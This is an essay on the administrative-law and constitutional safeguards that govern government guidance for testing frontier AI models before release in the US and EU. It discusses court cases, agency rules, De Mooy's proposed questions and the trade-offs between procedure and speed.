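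Suppose a government office recommends a hacking test with 200 tasks, and a developer proposes its own test with 80 harder ones. Without safeguards, an official might say only that the choice "may raise questions", and the developer would probably run the recommended test to be safe. If the official had to give written reasons within ten days, they might explain that none of the 80 tasks involves industrial control systems, and the developer could add some. If the official wrote only that this was not the recommended test, the developer could appeal to someone outside the testing team, who would find it hard to uphold that answer. Once the office had accepted the test and published its reasons, other developers could propose similar tests without having to argue the same points again.

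### Which federal rules are in force

In October 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to adopt their own procedures for guidance (Executive Order 13891). In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Crews (2026) counts 32 agencies that did. President Biden cancelled the order on his first day in office, and Crews lists 22 agencies that then revoked their rules.

His list omits the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and CAISI. The department's *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2020) generally required White House review and at least 30 days of public comment for significant guidance. The department rescinded this rule on 18 December 2024, saying in the Federal Register (2024) that it took away "necessary flexibility". It does not appear to have restored the rule, which was part 29 of its title in the federal code. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's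 online edition of the code, listed the Commerce Secretary's regulations only up to part 28. NIST still invites comments on its AI drafts, but no longer under a departmental rule.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's revocation of the 2019 order, according to Notice & Comment's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025). It is unclear whether this revived the order, and even if it did, agencies that had repealed their procedures would have to write new ones. The Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), a memo from the Attorney General, declares guidance unlawful when it substitutes for rulemaking. The memo is addressed only to the department's employees, but Foley & Lardner's *Renewed Prohibition on Use of Sub-Regulatory Guidance* (2025) suggests that it could change how the government brings fraud cases.

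The Defense Department kept its rule, *Notice-and-comment procedures*, which was in force in June 2026 and requires at least 30 days of comment on significant guidance unless officials find good cause to skip it. The NSA, whose director sets the threshold for covered models, is part of the department. But the rule exempts guidance on national security functions, so it almost certainly does not guarantee AI developers a comment period on the threshold.

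The FDA's procedures have lasted longest, probably because they are in a statute, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that wants tighter control of agencies, describes them in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* as a notable exception in a long series of failures. It also claims that agencies "essentially ignored" the 2007 bulletin. The bulletin's current status is uncertain, and it never gave companies a right to sue.

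### What American courts will review

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment, and most guidance falls into these categories. To challenge guidance in court, a company usually has to show that the guidance is "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), this means that the agency has finished making its decision and that the decision has legal consequences.

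Companies' best-known argument against guidance that binds in practice comes from *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), in which power companies and other industries challenged Environmental Protection Agency guidance on monitoring emissions. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote that guidance is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. The court set the guidance aside.

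Lawyers disagree about what the case decided. The Office of Management and Budget cited it as an example of guidance that should have gone through notice and comment. But Strauss (2019), in *Domesticating Guidance*, argues that the famous passage was unnecessary to the result. He reads the court as finding that the guidance was final, then rejecting it because it misinterpreted the agency's own regulation. If he is right, a company would have to show that the guidance was wrong, and evidence of pressure alone would not be enough.

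In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court took a much narrower view of when guidance binds. The Environmental Protection Agency had advised its regional offices on permits for coal mines in Appalachia. The court looked mainly at the guidance's legal effect. Because the agency could not punish anyone for ignoring the guidance or rely on it to defend a permit denial, the court held that the guidance was not final and the mining companies could not challenge it yet. The judges accepted that applicants might feel pressure to comply, but an applicant would have to wait until the agency denied a permit and then challenge the denial.

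Under the 2014 test, a developer could not challenge NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations. It probably also could not challenge an NSA decision that its model is covered, because the executive order attaches no legal duty to that decision. *Appalachian Power* might help a developer that could prove officials reject every alternative to their own tests, but it would need the confidential text or a witness to prove this. Even then, the government could argue that the framework concerns military or foreign affairs, which the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from notice and comment.

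The directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market clearly had legal effect. However, Congress excluded decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Commerce Department relied on that law, as seems likely, Anthropic's main remaining claims would have been that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The government's strongest way to pressure a developer is therefore also one of the hardest to challenge in court.

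### Advice backed by threats

The First Amendment limits what officials can do through informal threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission described its notices as advice.

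*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned guidance letters that Maria Vullo issued after a school shooting, when she headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the state's new AI oversight office. The letters encouraged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA also alleged that she had privately offered to overlook violations by the insurance market Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by coercing companies to punish the NRA's speech. To identify coercion, judges consider the official's words, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A lower court later ruled Vullo immune from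 damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

These cases would help an AI developer only if the threat was aimed at speech. If an official threatened export controls because a company had criticised the president, or because its chatbot gave unwelcome answers about politics, the company would have a strong claim. But an official who asked the company to delay a model that could hack into power stations would have a security reason unrelated to anyone's opinions. The developer could argue that releasing software is speech, but courts have not settled how far this applies to AI models. The developer would also need evidence of the threat, which is one reason the five senators' question about export controls matters.

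### What European courts allow

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the European Banking Authority's voluntary guidelines on how banks design and sell products to the public (case C-911/19). The French regulator had announced that it would apply the guidelines and expected banks to comply, and a French banking federation challenged the announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that nobody could ask it to annul the guidelines directly, because they were not legally binding, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid, including whether the Authority had exceeded its powers. The Court upheld the guidelines.

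A developer would struggle to use this route against the code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the French case began with an announcement by a national regulator, whereas the European Commission supervises these models itself. The developer would probably have to wait for a decision addressed to it, such as a fine, and challenge that in the EU courts. It could then argue that the Commission had punished it for departing from the code even though it had met its duties under the AI Act in another way.

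In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice decided that it could interpret a harmonised standard as part of EU law, although a private standards body had written it, because the Commission had requested the standard and it had legal effects. The standard covered crushed stone, and the case began when an Irish builder sued its supplier over stone that had damaged a building. A developer could therefore ask a court to settle the meaning of a future harmonised standard for AI. The ruling did not resolve how a company could challenge the validity of such a standard. It also does not clearly extend to the code, because following the code does not give companies a presumption that they comply with the law.

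### Why the regulated company seldom sues

Strauss observes that guidance is seldom litigated, even though it is common. The most obvious reason is that a company has to go on dealing with the officials it sues. A case can also easily last longer than a frontier model stays competitive. Anthropic negotiated and built a new filter, and its models were available again within three weeks. Winning may not help much either, because if a court finds only that an agency should have taken comments, the agency can take them and adopt much the same document.

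In most of these cases, someone other than the company under direct pressure sued. Trade associations brought the American mining case and the French banking case. Publishers sued in *Bantam Books* after the distributor had given in. In *Vullo*, the NRA sued, while several insurance companies settled with the regulator. A challenge to the AI testing framework might come from a small developer that officials left out, or a customer that lost access to a model. They would have less to fear from officials, but they would first have to persuade a judge that the framework had harmed them.

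### De Mooy's five questions

Since courts offer so little help, the design of the framework itself matters more. The AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that officials may reasonably review powerful models before release. She argues that developers, customers and members of Congress should be able to answer these questions about the process:

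- What makes a model covered?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy would let a model go on sale when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons, and developers could appeal to another government authority. She says roughly 100 organisations are approved for early access, with no published criteria for joining them. She also wants yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general.

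De Mooy suggests modeling AI reviews on export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds at which its rules applied, but kept its methods of assessment classified. For AI, she proposes a public threshold, so that developers know when to expect a review, and secret tests to determine the result.

The comparison with encryption works better for thresholds based on computing power than for those based on a model's abilities. An encryption company knows the length of its keys before it sells anything, and an AI developer can calculate roughly how much computing power a training run will take, but the developer cannot know in advance how good the model will be at hacking. De Mooy recognises that computing power is only a rough screen, because better algorithms and later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the threshold.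 Officials could use computing power to decide which models to test, and publish a general description of the abilities that make a model covered. For example, a model might be covered if it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a major operating system without human help. Developers would know what to prepare for, but not which systems the testers would use.

### The safeguards in three cases

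| Safeguard | US testing framework | EU code of practice | US bank guidance after 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No; the cyber threshold is also classified | Yes | Yes |
| Public comment | No; selected companies edited a draft | Nearly 1,000 participants worked on the drafts | Optional |
| Another method | Not known | Allowed by the AI Act, but no published decision yet | Allowed; examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance |
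| Written reasons | Not known | The Commission must send preliminary findings before a fine | Examiners put formal findings in writing |
| Independent appeal | Not known | EU courts can review fines | Internal appeal required by statute |
| Training | Not known | Not known | The OCC sent its 2026 announcement to all examiners |
| Review date | Not known | Updates possible, but no fixed expiry date | None |
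| Conflict-of-interest rules | Not known | Independent experts led the drafting; companies choose their own evaluators | Federal ethics laws apply to the officials who write it |

The framework may contain some of these safeguards, but a developer cannot use an appeal procedure it does not know about. Banks have the most formal safeguards, yet Parrillo's interviews suggest that many would still defer to their examiners.

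### The argument over procedure and speed

These procedures could make guidance worse by slowing it down. NIST took comments on its draft for automated benchmark tests for about two months in early 2026, and developers released several new models that year. If officials need six months to correct a flawed test, evaluators may spend those months producing misleading results. Publishing too much can also expose the test questions. If every document requires a comment period and an economic analysis, officials may give their advice by telephone or not at all. The health department made similar objections when it repealed its own guidance rule. According to Paragon Health Institute, it even opposed the requirement to put a disclaimer on each document.

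Strauss defends guidance more generally, on the ground that an agency cannot write a regulation for every detail. He notes that in 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration's rules took up two inches of library shelf, while its technical guidance took up well over forty feet. Without that guidance, he argues, inspectors would each apply their own, possibly secret, understanding of the rules.

Strauss therefore recommends guidance that binds the agency's staff but leaves companies free to comply in another way. The worst arrangement binds companies while officials can ignore their own document. In his view, courts that demand notice and comment whenever guidance is "binding in practice" discourage the good arrangement along with the bad one. Agencies respond by giving less advice or adding disclaimers that nobody can rely on. He would rather have judges decide whether the guidance is lawful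 and well reasoned.

Robert Anthony wanted agencies to take public comment before issuing any guidance that binds companies in practice, even if it formally binds only agency staff. Strauss's answer depends on appeals within the agency that many companies are afraid to make, and *National Mining* makes it hard to challenge the guidance in court instead.

His defence also applies poorly to the American testing framework, because he defends guidance that everyone can read. If developers feel they cannot refuse, the framework comes close to the arrangement he considers worst, since the executive order gives them no right to enforce it against the government.

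The objection about speed is strongest against comment before publication. Officials could publish urgent guidance at once, take comments afterwards and set a date for revising it, as the American Bar Association recommended in 1993 for cases where earlier comment is impractical. Training and conflict-of-interest rules do not delay new documents. Written reasons and appeals take time in individual cases, but deadlines can limit the delay. To avoid exposing tests, officials can keep the questions and tools secret, as De Mooy proposes, without hiding the rest of the process.

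The worry that officials will switch to private advice is harder to answer. The FDA's regulation bars the agency from using speeches or letters to announce new expectations to a broad audience for the first time, but it does not cover a telephone call to one company. The 2007 bulletin likewise covers only statements of general application. Neither would have covered the administration's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. A rule could instead require officials to record each request to delay or restrict a model, along with the legal authority for it, and report the total to Congress. Officials could still act within hours in an emergency.
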